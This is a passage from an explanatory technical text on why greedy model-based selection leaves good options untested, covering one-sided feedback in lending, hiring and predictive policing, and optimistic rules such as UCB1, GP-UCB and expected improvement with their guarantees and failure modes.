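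Let c be the cutoff and c + τ the group's true value, so its members are slightly better than they need to be. If the starting data include n′ of them and the model is linear, the group's predicted value is the average of n′ results, which is normally distributed around c + τ with a standard deviation of 1/√n′. If τ is at most 1/√n′, the prediction falls below c at least about 16% of the time, and a 10% chance is enough for the published proof. When it does fall below c, the lender rejects the next member of the group, gains no data, and so rejects every later member too. The expected total loss therefore grows in proportion to τ times the number of rounds.

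Suppose the starting data include 25 members of the group and τ is 0.2. In 16% of runs, the lender starts by rejecting the group. In those runs, it turns away about 1,000 worthwhile applicants over the next 10,000 applicants and forgoes about 200 units of value. In the other runs, it starts by approving the group, but a few poor results can still pull the average below the cutoff, after which it permanently stops approving them.

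The theorem applies to groups close to the cutoff. If τ were 0.6 in this example, the first prediction would fall below the cutoff only 0.1% of the time. Averaged over runs, the loss from a bad first prediction is at most about 0.17/√n′ per member, whatever τ is. More starting data reduces this loss, but more time does not, so small groups are most at risk.

Unlike the varied patients in the contextual bandit problems described earlier, members of this group all get the same prediction from the model, so once that prediction is too low, none of them are approved.

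### Extra credit for uncertainty

Jiang and colleagues' solution is to approve an applicant if

μ(x·β̂) + ρ√(xᵀA⁻¹x) > c,

where β̂ is the current estimate of β, A is the sum of xxᵀ over all labelled applicants, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. The square root is large for applicants unlike those the lender has approved before. For the isolated group it equals 1/√n′ if v has length 1. With 25 members in the data and ρ = 2, the bonus is 0.4, which cuts the chance of rejecting the group at the start from 16% to 0.1%. The bonus falls to 0.2 after 100 members, so a group that really is below the cutoff does not keep getting loans.

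They prove that, with a suitable ρ, total loss grows at most roughly as √T, even if an adversary chooses the applicants. (A later section explains the general theory of this kind of optimism.) For comparison, they analyse a lender that approves everyone for a while and then fixes its model permanently. Their bound on that lender's total loss grows as T^(2/3).

They tested the rule on ten public data sets, including records of credit, marketing and blood donation. These data sets have outcomes for every case, so they could hide the outcomes of rejected cases and still calculate the loss. The first model used 5% of the data. They set the cutoff so that either 50% or 70% of cases were below it, which gave 20 settings for each type of model.

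| | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Settings with a lower loss than greedy | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Median reduction in loss | 29% | 8% |
| Largest reduction | 68% | 43% |

In the three logistic settings without an improvement, the two rules performed almost equally well. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the logistic models handled cases in batches of 100 or 1,000 and the linear models handled them one at a time. The results also somewhat overstate the benefit of the bonus, because the team tuned its size separately for each setting. A real lender could not do this without knowing the outcomes of the applicants it had rejected.

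Exploration does not always help. Jiang and colleagues cite a spam-filtering study by Sculley in which a simple greedy strategy did better than Helmbold and colleagues' method. Perhaps emails vary enough for a greedy filter to correct most of its own errors.

### Provisional approvals

The bonus formula relies on the model being close to linear. Neural networks have no equally simple measure of uncertainty, so Pacchiano and colleagues propose a method called PLOT, for pseudo-label optimism. It tests whether the existing data would contradict a favourable view of a new applicant. After a first round in which the lender approves everyone, each round goes as follows:

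1. The lender trains a network on all the applicants it has approved, using their real outcomes.
2. From the new applicants this network would reject, it picks some at random.
3. It adds them to the data as if they had already repaid, and trains a copy of the network on the enlarged data.
4. It approves every new applicant whom the copy predicts will repay.
5. It discards the made-up outcomes and records the real ones for the loans it made.

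Suppose a bank's model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying as the share of similar past borrowers who repaid, and the bank approves anyone with an estimate of at least 50%.

| Similar borrowers who repaid | Share with one made-up repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 (50%) | Approve |
| 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 (33%) | Reject |
| 10 of 21 | 11 of 22 (50%) | Approve |
| 100 of 250 | 101 of 251 (40%) | Reject |

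One made-up repayment can change the decision only when the evidence is thin or the case is close. If the bank wrongly approves an applicant, the real outcome replaces the made-up one and makes the next such approval less likely.

The second row also shows a weakness. If 60% of a group would repay, there is a 16% chance that its first two borrowers both default, after which the bank in this counting model never lends to the group again. Pacchiano and colleagues' proof that total regret grows at most logarithmically requires the weight on the made-up outcomes to rise at least as fast as √t, where t is the round, but in the experiments the weight was always 1. The proof also assumes that no applicant's chance of repaying is close to 50%, which excludes borderline groups like the one in Jiang and colleagues' theorem.

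PLOT still did well in those experiments. Pacchiano and colleagues ran it for 2,000 rounds of 32 cases on data sets about income, bank marketing and handwritten digits, where the digit task was to accept only fives. They compared it with greedy selection, random exploration, and NeuralUCB, which adds an uncertainty bonus to a network's predictions. PLOT's regret was competitive on the income and bank data and the lowest on the digits, and it varied less between runs than that of greedy selection or NeuralUCB. Among cases the ordinary network rejected, PLOT was three to five times as likely to accept a truly positive case as a negative one, so it was doing more than exploring at random. Each result is an average of only five runs.

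### Evidence from hiring

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied this problem using a large American company's records of 88,666 applications for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire, so nobody knows how the other applicants would have done.

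The team trained a model on the 2,617 applicants interviewed before 2018 to predict who would be hired if interviewed. It then simulated two ways of screening the 39,947 applicants who followed, retraining after every 100. The greedy version picked the applicants the model rated most likely to be hired. The other version added a bonus to that prediction for applicants whose backgrounds were unusual in the training data. Both picked as many people as the recruiters had.

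| | Recruiters | Greedy model | Model with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of those picked who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic share of those picked | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those picked | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Since the models often picked people whom the recruiters had not interviewed, the team estimated those people's chances from similar applicants who had been interviewed. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed something important that the data left out. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the team could check for this by comparing strict recruiters' picks with lenient recruiters' picks. The strict recruiters' picks did no better in interviews, which suggests that recruiters had no such insight.

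The greedy model passed over many applicants whom the company would have been about as likely to hire as those it picked. This would be expected if the model had false lows among unfamiliar applicants, but the study does not show that exploration corrected them. The greedy model had the higher estimated hire rate overall. Its rate seemed to decline until the two models were about equal, but the estimates were too noisy to establish a difference. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned during the 16 months, which may be partly because each could learn only from those of its picks whom recruiters had also interviewed. Learning showed a benefit only in a simulation in which one group's hire rate rose steadily. The model with the bonus detected that change much sooner, especially when the greedy model had rarely picked that group.

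"Quality" in this study also means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it. If interviewers were biased, the models learned to predict their bias.

### When the score predicts danger

In lending and hiring, a high score predicts a good outcome, and the lasting error is a missed opportunity. Other scores predict harm, such as fraud. Suppose an insurer investigates a type of claim only if its model predicts that more than 5% of such claims are fraudulent. If the model predicts 8% for a type whose true rate is 3%, investigators find about 30 frauds in the first 1,000 claims, and the prediction comes down. If it predicts 3% for a type whose true rate is 8%, nobody investigates, and the insurer keeps paying about 80 fraudulent claims in every 1,000.

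In both lending and fraud checks, the model's lasting error is an underestimate, but in fraud checks it underestimates danger. A danger score can instead stay too high if flagging a case hides its outcome. Raman and colleagues give two examples. People rarely check the messages that a filter marks as spam, and when someone is kept in prison because of a predicted risk of reoffending, nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

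| Decision | High score means | Outcome known if the score is | Lasting error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Likely to repay | High | Score too low | Good borrowers refused |
| Fraud check | Likely fraud | High | Score too low | Fraud missed |
| Spam filter | Likely spam | Low | Score too high | Wanted mail lost |
| Release from prison | Likely to reoffend | Low | Score too high | Safe prisoners held |

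An error can persist when it puts a case on the side of the cutoff where nobody sees the outcome. Which errors persist therefore depends on both what the score predicts and which decision reveals the outcome.

Predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers, resembles the fraud check. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city with two areas and one officer. Each day the officer visits one area, picked at random with probability proportional to its recorded crimes, and adds any crime discovered to the record. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, about 52% of visits should go to the second area for policing to match crime. Instead, the second area's share rises towards 100%. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the starting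 records and on chance. When each area starts with one recorded crime, every split is equally likely.

This is worse than ordinary one-sided feedback. The officer visits both areas, at least at first, but the model counts crimes without allowing for the number of visits. Visiting an area more often therefore makes it look more dangerous, so one area gets too much policing and the other too little.

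Including crimes reported by residents reduces the error, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is there. If the model gives reports and discoveries equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts the second area's share at 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. The remaining error is larger when crime rates differ more. For two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, the formula gives the first area 60% of visits instead of the correct 57%. Both results depend on the assumption that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in every area, and Ensign and colleagues point out that real reporting is uneven.

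Their own remedy is to discard some discovered crimes before the model sees them. If 90% of visits go to one area, the team drops 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. This filter cancels the effect of the extra visits. In simulations with the Oakland data, it brought the urn-like counting model to the correct split. The team also tried it on PredPol, a commercial policing program whose allocations had fluctuated wildly from run to run. The filtered allocations were still noisy, but they varied around the correct split. The filter works only while officers still visit both areas, because it cannot supply records from an area nobody visits.

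## How does optimism about uncertain designs correct underestimates?

Greedy selection can leave a good design untested because its predicted value is too low. One remedy is to rank each design by the highest value it could plausibly have, given the measurements so far, instead of by its predicted value. A design with a low prediction can then come first if the prediction is uncertain enough. Theorists call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. Both PLOT and the loan rule from Jiang and colleagues use it.

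The usual way to calculate a plausible upper value is to add a bonus to the prediction, such as two standard deviations.

### The six-design campaign, continued

The six-design campaign stopped after four tests, when the incumbent was worth 7, leaving D (predicted value 4, true value 9) and E (predicted value 5, true value 3) untested. Suppose the surrogate also gives a standard deviation s for each prediction, and the team adds a bonus of 2s to the predicted value. The team then tests D only if its score, 4 + 2s, is more than 7, which requires s to be more than 1.5. If s is 3, D scores 10, so the team tests it, measures 9 and finds the best design.

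Optimism may also use up one of the team's tests. If E's standard deviation is also 3, its score is 11, so the team tests E first and measures only 3. If it is 0.5, E's score is 6 and the team never tests it.

The bonus only has to raise D's score above the incumbent, even if the score stays below D's true value. With s = 2, D's score is 8, which is 1 too low but still beats the incumbent. With s = 1, the score is 6, and the campaign stops where it did before. Optimism therefore depends on the surrogate's estimates of its own uncertainty. A later section covers what happens when those estimates are wrong.

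### Why an optimistic choice is good or informative

The bonus is meant to make most scores too high. It turns many underestimates into overestimates, which testing the top-ranked designs already corrects.

The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives two reasons why an option can have the highest score. Its average result so far may be high, in which case it is probably a good choice. Or its bonus may be large because the learner has rarely tried it, and trying it again will give the learner more information and shrink the bonus. An option that still has the highest score after many tries must therefore be nearly as good as the best.

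The proof is short. Let b be the bonus for each design, and suppose every true value f is within b of its prediction f̂. Then

f(best) ≤ f̂(best) + b(best) ≤ f̂(pick) + b(pick) ≤ f(pick) + 2b(pick).

The first step holds because the upper value of the best design is at least its true value. The second holds because the pick has the highest score, and the third because the pick's prediction is too high by at most b(pick). The pick's regret is therefore at most twice its own bonus. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states the same result in terms of the confidence interval, whose width is 2b.

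Greedy selection has no such limit, because its regret also depends on the underestimate of the best design, and testing the chosen design may not correct that error. Under the optimistic rule, a large bonus for the best design would raise that design's score. If the team still picks another design, that design must score at least as high. The bound on regret therefore excludes the underestimate of the best design and depends only on the design the team is about to test.

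Optimism also helps the learner rule out decoys, which are wrong models that correctly predict the value of the design they rate highest. In the earlier two-design example, the true model and the decoy both predict 0.5 for A, but for B the true model predicts 0.8 and the decoy predicts 0.2. An optimistic learner scores each design by the highest value predicted by any model still consistent with the data. B's score is therefore 0.8, so the learner tests B and refutes the decoy. This works for any decoy as long as the true model is on the list and the learner does not wrongly rule it out. The best design's score then never falls below its true value, while repeated tests of the design the decoy rates highest bring that design's score down to its own, lower true value.

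### UCB1, for options tested separately

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced a simple optimistic rule for options whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. They called it UCB1, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The learner tries every option once, then always chooses the option with the highest value of

x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ),

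where x̄ⱼ is the average payoff of option j so far, nⱼ is the number of times the learner has tried it, and n is the total number of tries. While the learner neglects an option, nⱼ stays the same but ln n keeps growing. The option's score therefore rises until the learner tries it again, however badly it did before.

In the earlier example of two options that succeed 60% and 40% of the time, a greedy learner permanently abandoned the better one in the 16% of runs where that option failed on its first try and the worse one succeeded. After the same bad start, UCB1 returns to the better option by the seventh try at the latest, even if the worse option has succeeded every time, because by then the better option's score is 1.89 and the other's is 1.85.

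Auer and colleagues prove that the expected total regret of UCB1 after n tries is at most

8 Σ (ln n)/Δᵢ + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the difference between the average payoffs of the best option and option i, and the sums cover the inferior options. In the example, Δ is 0.2. After 100,000 tries the bound is about 461, whereas a greedy learner would lose at least 3,200 on average from the runs in which it is stuck. After 100 tries the bound is 185, which says nothing, since a learner that chose the worse option every time would lose only 20.

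The standard bonus is also larger than necessary for many problems. In simulations of 100,000 tries, Auer and colleagues found that a version with a bonus adjusted to each option's observed variance did substantially better than UCB1, although they could not prove a bound for it. A rule that explored at random, with a probability that fell over time, did best on most test problems when they tuned it to each one, but its results quickly got worse when it was poorly tuned.

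UCB1 is of little use for a large library like the LRRK2 team's, because it has to try every option before it can rank them. Such a team needs a surrogate that estimates both the values of untested designs and how uncertain those estimates are.

### GP-UCB, for surrogates that generalise

A Gaussian process, the model behind kriging, is a common surrogate of this kind. Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998) explain in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions* that the values of similar designs probably differ from the overall average in the same direction. The model therefore treats the values of all designs as random quantities whose correlation falls as the designs become less alike. The formula for this correlation is called the kernel.

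The simplest case has one exact measurement, y. Suppose that before the measurement every design had an expected value m and a standard deviation σ. For a design whose correlation with the tested one is ρ, the model then gives

prediction = m + ρ(y − m), standard deviation = σ√(1 − ρ²).

The next table shows the results for m = 5, σ = 2 and y = 7.

| Correlation with the tested design | Prediction | Standard deviation | Prediction plus two standard deviations |
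|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the tested design) | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 |

No untested design has a prediction above 7, so a greedy team would stop. An optimistic team would test a design that is moderately similar to the incumbent. Designs that are very similar to the incumbent have higher predictions, but they are unlikely to be much better.

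Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, turned this into a rule called GP-UCB. In round t, the team tests the design with the highest value of

μ(x) + √βₜ · s(x),

where μ(x) is the prediction for design x, s(x) is its standard deviation, and βₜ grows slowly with t. The growth matters for the same reason as in UCB1, because it eventually brings the team back to regions it has neglected.

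A fixed multiple of s does not guarantee this. Even a bonus of five standard errors failed when Jones tried it on a one-variable problem. The starting measurements made the curve look smoother than it was, so the standard errors were too small. Further measurements increased them, but the region with the best point still had a worse score than the incumbent, so the search would never have returned to it.

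With the βₜ from Srinivas and colleagues' proof, the bonus can offset some overconfidence. For six designs and a 10% chance that any of the upper values is too low, the bonus in round 5 is 3.95 standard deviations. If s were only 1 for both D and E, their scores would be 7.95 and 8.95. The team would test E and then D, although D's true value is five standard deviations above its prediction.

### Other rules that use uncertainty

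Three other common rules also use the standard deviation, but none of them adds a bonus to the prediction.

The first is probability of improvement. The team sets a target T above the incumbent's value and tests the design most likely to exceed it. The score is

Φ((μ − T)/s),

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. As the team takes more measurements near the incumbent, s becomes small there, and so does the chance of reaching the target. The highest score is then somewhere less explored.

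This rule is very sensitive to the target. Suppose the six-design library also had a design G, with a prediction of 7.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and D's standard deviation were 3. G would have an 84% chance of beating 7 and D only a 16% chance, so the team would test G for a gain of about 0.1. If the target were 7.5, D's chance would be 12% and G's almost zero, so the team would test D instead. By the 11th round of one of Jones's examples, a search with a target 25% better than the surrogate's best prediction had reached the region of the best point, while a search with a target 1% better was still concentrated around the incumbent. Jones recommends using many targets in each round, grouping the resulting designs and testing one from each group. This reached the right region in the second round.

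Expected improvement, described earlier as a basis for stopping rules, also accounts for the size of the gain. It is 0.25 for D and 0.11 for G, so the team would test D without having to set a target. Expected improvement is always above zero for untested designs with uncertain predictions, but it shrinks for designs close to the incumbent as the team takes more measurements there. The next table shows how D's scores depend on its standard deviation, with an incumbent of 7.

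| D's standard deviation | Prediction plus two standard deviations | Probability of beating 7 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.1% | 0.0004 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 8 | 7% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 10 | 16% | 0.25 |

In *Chapter 7 Optimization*, Gramacy compared expected improvement with greedy selection on the test function described earlier, again with 100 random starts. Greedy selection missed the best answer in about half of the runs, while expected improvement missed it in a handful. Part of the difference may be because the expected improvement runs searched for each new design from up to four random points as well as from the incumbent.

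The third rule, Thompson sampling, draws one complete function at random from the Gaussian process in each round, with likelier functions having a higher chance of being drawn. The team then tests the design with the highest value under that function. A design's chance of being tested next therefore equals its probability of being the best, as estimated by the surrogate. If D's standard deviation is 3, its drawn value beats the incumbent's 7 in 16% of draws. The rule isn't strictly optimistic, because half of the values drawn for any one design are below its prediction. It returns to neglected designs because their values vary widely from draw to draw, so some of these designs occasionally rank first.

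*On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) reports proofs that Thompson sampling still has total regret of the same order as GP-UCB. Gramacy's practical objection is that random choices can waste expensive measurements, although a little extra randomness does less harm when the measurements are already noisy.

### What the GP-UCB guarantee says

Srinivas and colleagues prove their simplest bound for a finite set of N designs. It makes three assumptions:

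- The true values are a random draw from the same Gaussian process that the team uses as its surrogate, so the kernel is correct.
- Each design's value has a variance of at most 1 before any measurements.
- The measurement noise is independent and normal, with a known standard deviation σ.

The team chooses δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and sets βₜ = 2 ln(Nt²π²/(6δ)). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret after T rounds is at most

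√(C · T · β_T · γ_T), with C = 8/ln(1 + 1/σ²),

for every T. Here γ_T is the maximum information gain, the most that any T measurements could reveal about the true values.

The proof starts from the earlier result that the regret of each pick is at most twice its bonus. Measuring a design with standard deviation s provides ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²) units of information, so testing a more uncertain design provides more information. The total information from all the tests cannot exceed γ_T. If γ_T grows slowly, the team cannot keep finding very uncertain designs, so the bonuses and the regret shrink. The best design tested has a regret no higher than the average.

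How fast γ_T grows depends on the kernel. With d features, it grows as d ln T for linear functions and as (ln T)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions. In both cases the average regret falls towards zero in the long run. But a campaign of 1,000 tests is too short to count as the long run for the squared exponential kernel, since (ln T)^(d+1) already exceeds 1,000 with only three features.

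Even in the linear case, the regret bound guarantees little for a campaign of ordinary size. With 25,000 candidates with ten features, 670 tests, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a standard limit on γ_T implies that the average regret is at most about 2.4 times a design's initial standard deviation. The best design in such a problem would typically be only about 3 of those standard deviations better than the average one.

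The bonus in the theorem is also very large. For 25,000 candidates it is 5.1 standard deviations in the first round and 7.2 by round 670. In their experiments, Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing βₜ by 5, which would reduce these figures to 2.3 and 3.2, but the proof does not cover the smaller bonus. On temperature readings from 46 sensors, GP-UCB and expected improvement did about equally well, and clearly better than probability of improvement or testing the point with the highest prediction.

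A second theorem applies to every function whose complexity, as measured by the kernel, is below a known limit, without assuming that the true function is a random draw. It requires a much larger bonus, which with δ = 0.1 would exceed 300 standard deviations by round 100. A team that used this bonus would in practice ignore the predictions and test whichever design was most uncertain.

*Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) improves the earlier bounds while keeping the random-draw assumption. It proves that total regret for the squared exponential kernel grows roughly as √T, times a logarithmic factor whose exponent doesn't depend on d. The proof uses the fact that GP-UCB's tests cluster around the best design, so they provide much less information than γ_T allows for.

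Iwazaki proves a similar result for Matérn kernels, which describe rougher functions and have a smoothness parameter ν. The proof requires 2ν + d to be at most ν², and the common choice ν = 2.5 meets this condition only with a single feature. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) relaxes the condition with an argument that applies to both Thompson sampling and GP-UCB. High dimensions remain difficult under both results. Iwazaki warns that the constants hidden in the new bound depend on d, and that the bound can grow faster than T even if d increases only as fast as ln T.

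### Why a general guarantee requires testing everywhere

All of these bounds assume something about how smooth the true function is. If a team assumes only that the function is continuous, then by the theorem of Törn and Žilinskas, a search is sure to find the best point only if its tests are dense, meaning that they eventually come arbitrarily close to every design. Otherwise, the function could have a narrow peak inside a gap that the search never enters. The peak would not change any of the search's measurements, so the search would make the same choices as it would without the peak and miss it.

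Jones reports proofs that, under certain conditions, probability of improvement and expected improvement produce tests that are dense in the design space. Using a fixed multiple of the standard error does not, as the example with five standard errors illustrates. But Gramacy points out that expected improvement converges only in the sense that it eventually explores everywhere, which completely random search also does.

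Testing designs across the whole range quickly becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. Suppose each setting runs from 0 to 1, and the team wants every possible design to be within 0.1 of a tested one in every setting. A grid needs five values per setting, which makes 25 tests for two settings, 3,125 for five and nearly 10 million for ten. Even then, the team could miss a peak narrower than the grid spacing.

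A surrogate reduces the testing this requires by ruling out some functions that fit the data. If the kernel implies that values change slowly, a narrow peak between two tests is implausible and the team doesn't need to look for it. Known results on total regret show that the reduction depends on how much the team assumes. Srinivas and colleagues give a bound that grows as d√T for linear functions. They cite a result that regret grows at least as fast as T^((d+1)/(d+2)) for Lipschitz functions, where the only assumption is a limit on how fast values change. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) gives a worst-case lower bound of T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) for Matérn kernels.

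A team can use these rates to calculate how many times as many tests it would need to halve its average regret. The table ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

| What the team assumes | 2 features | 10 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Matérn kernel, ν = 2.5 | 7 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Lipschitz | 16 | 4,096 | 4.2 million |

The Matérn and Lipschitz rows describe the hardest functions that each assumption allows, and a typical function may be much easier. Iwazaki's bound is lower because it applies to random draws rather than the worst case.

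With ten features, a team that has run 100 tests would need 400 in total to halve its average regret under the linear assumption, and 6,400 under the Matérn one. Choosing a smoother surrogate can make the search appear to need fewer tests, but it does not make the true function smoother. Where the true function is rougher than the surrogate, the plausible upper values may be too low, and a very good design can again go untested.

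## When does optimism fail, and does a conservative surrogate make matters worse?

An optimistic rule can bring back a neglected design only if the surrogate assigns it high uncertainty. In the six-design campaign, D's prediction was 5 too low, and when its stated standard deviation was only 1, even the optimistic team never tested it. D is then a confident false low, meaning that its prediction is much too low and its uncertainty is too small to make up for the error.

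If the stated standard deviation were right and the errors were normal, a prediction would be five or more standard deviations too low for only about one design in 3.5 million. An error like D's therefore usually means the standard deviation is wrong. Smaller misses are common even when it is right. In a library of 25,000 candidates, about 570 would have true values more than two standard deviations above their predictions, but only those better than the incumbent matter.

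### Misleading first measurements

Kriging uses the same measurements to make predictions and to estimate their standard errors, so an unlucky starting sample can distort both. In the earlier example from Jones, the first measurements made the curve look too smooth, so even a bonus of five standard errors failed.

Expected improvement does reach the best region of the same curve, but only after what Jones calls "fairly exhaustive search around the initial best point". At first, only points close to the current best point have a high expected improvement. A campaign with a small budget could end before the search reached that region.

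Jones blames both failures on working in two stages. The team first fits the surrogate, including the parameters that describe how much and how quickly values vary, and then treats those parameters as correct when it chooses the next test. Jones's alternative combines the stages. For each candidate point, the team assumes that the curve reaches some target value there, refits all the parameters under that assumption, and calculates how likely the real data would be. It then tests the point where the assumption makes the data most likely. PLOT, the lending method that adds made-up repayments to the data, uses a similar idea.

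Because the parameters have to accommodate a good value, smooth-looking data can no longer rule one out in advance. The method even works on the sine wave measured only at its crests, where ordinary kriging gives zero uncertainty. On the deceptive curve, it found the right region after 12 measurements when Jones set the target to the true best value, and after 15 when he used several targets. Probability of improvement with many targets needed only 10 measurements, but it still relies on the ordinary standard errors.

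### Uncertainty estimates that shrink too fast

Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proved that expected improvement can fail permanently when its parameters are estimated. *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (2007) had already studied the easier case in which the right covariance is known. With fixed parameters and a kernel that is not too smooth, the best value found converges to the true best for every function in a class defined by the kernel. But most teams estimate the parameters as they go, and Bull shows that on some smooth functions the search will then almost certainly never get within some fixed distance of the best value, however many measurements it makes.

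The trouble comes from the estimated scale σ̂, which multiplies every standard deviation. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate is

σ̂² = R²/n,

where n is the number of measurements and R² reflects how much the fitted surface has to vary to pass through them all. For a given kernel, R² never falls as data accumulate, but it also never exceeds a fixed limit that depends on the true function. The estimate therefore shrinks about as fast as 1/n. Extra measurements around the incumbent make the surrogate more certain about distant regions, even if they carry no information about them.

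Suppose R has levelled off at 3, and a distant region has a predicted value 1 below the incumbent. The measurements give no other information about the region, so its standard deviation is σ̂.

| Measurements | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Expected improvement after Bull's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 36 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.76 |
| 81 | 0.33 | 0.0001 | 0.76 |
| 144 | 0.25 | 0.000002 | 0.76 |

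Near the incumbent, the predicted value is about the same as the incumbent's, so expected improvement is about 0.4 standard deviations. It falls much more slowly there, so the search stays near the incumbent.

Bull fixes this by leaving out the division by n and setting σ̂² = R². If all the measurements so far are equal, the team must also choose points in a way that eventually covers the whole space, for example at random. Bull proves that this restores the convergence rates that hold for fixed parameters, though the size of the error now depends on how misleading the early data were. Alternatively, the team can choose a small share of the points at random throughout the search, which gives nearly the best possible worst-case rate even with the usual estimate σ̂.

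The repaired estimate would look odd to someone who fully trusted the Gaussian process model, because Bull's counterexample has stretches where the function is exactly flat, which is impossible under the model. But such functions could easily come up in practice, and Bull argues that a good search method should handle them. These proofs assume exact measurements. Petra (2025), in *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, notes that important questions about the method's convergence remain open.

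Expected improvement can still miss the minimum when the parameters are held fixed. *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement* (Yarotsky, 2011) uses the squared exponential kernel to minimise a one-variable function between −1 and 1. The search started at 0, the function's lowest point. It then tested −0.63, 0.77, 0.23, −0.1, 0.0036 and a point less than 0.00001 from 0, and every later test was closer still. If the function had a deeper dip in one of the gaps between these points, the search would never find it.

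The kernel causes this because it describes functions so smooth that their values on any short stretch determine them everywhere. Tests crowded around one point therefore leave the surrogate with almost no uncertainty across the whole range. Yarotsky recommends a rougher kernel, such as a Matérn one, or alternating the search with a fixed sequence of points that covers the range. Yarotsky also warns that many real searches run too few tests for this long-run behaviour to matter.

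### Neural surrogates far from their data

Many campaigns use neural networks, which need some other way to estimate uncertainty. A team can train several networks and measure how much they disagree (an ensemble), run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off (dropout), or fit a Gaussian process to the features a network has learned.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) explains why none of these estimates is certain to rise for an unfamiliar design. The networks in an ensemble may agree on the same wrong answer. Dropout does not measure distance from the training data. The Gaussian process does, but only between learned features, so its estimate can stay low if the network gives an unfamiliar design features similar to those of the training designs.

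One study trained surrogates on the airflow around fastback cars and tested them on cars with two other rear shapes, notchbacks and estates. The ensemble's relative error in surface pressure was 0.21 on both fastbacks and notchbacks but 0.28 on estates. The Gaussian process method gave higher uncertainty around the altered rear of the car, most of all on estates. Uncertainty estimates can therefore rise on unfamiliar designs, but a team has to check whether they rise enough.

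*Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) tested networks that approximate a particle-physics calculation. Their intervals should have contained the true value 68% of the time, but where training data were scarce, the networks were overconfident by roughly 5%, and by more when the data were less noisy. Standard conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to rescale the intervals, did not fix this, because it corrected overly wide intervals in the well-covered region by shrinking intervals everywhere. A new method that adjusts the intervals locally reduced the overconfidence. However, any local correction needs some data from the region concerned, so it cannot work in a blind spot, where there are no data.

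*GPU Forecasters* (2026) used a language model as a surrogate to predict how fast small programs would run on a graphics processor. Before further training, the model overestimated the speed of slow programs and underestimated the speed of the fastest ones, where false lows do the most harm. Training it only to be correct made it confident about programs it got badly wrong. Training that also rewarded confidence that matched its accuracy led to faster programs under most measurement budgets.

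Better calibration does not always help, though. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compared 15 surrogates on several benchmarks. On every benchmark, surrogates with better-calibrated uncertainty tended to end with higher regret, with correlations between calibration error and regret ranging from −0.08 to −0.88. The surrogates also differed in other ways, so this does not show that calibration is harmful. But calibration is averaged over many designs, so it can hide errors on the few that matter to a search. A surrogate whose 95% intervals contain exactly 95% of the true values could still miss the true value of every design in the best 5%.

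### Poor designs that would teach the most

Optimism can be wasteful even when the uncertainty estimates are right. An optimistic optimizer tests only designs that might be the best, but sometimes the most efficient way to choose between two good designs is to measure a third that is clearly bad.

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, give an example with three options. Each option has two features, and its value is the first feature times θ₁ plus the second times θ₂. The true θ₁ is 1 and the true θ₂ is 0, but the learner knows neither. With one choice of numbers, the options are:

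| Option | Features | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.99, 0.02) | 0.99 |

Option 3 beats option 1 only if θ₂ is more than half of θ₁, so the learner needs to know θ₂. It can observe θ₂ directly by measuring option 2. In a measurement of option 3, θ₂ has only a fiftieth of the weight, so the learner needs 2,500 of them to learn as much about θ₂ as it would from one measurement of option 2. Those 2,500 measurements add 25 to the regret, while the single measurement of option 2 adds 1.

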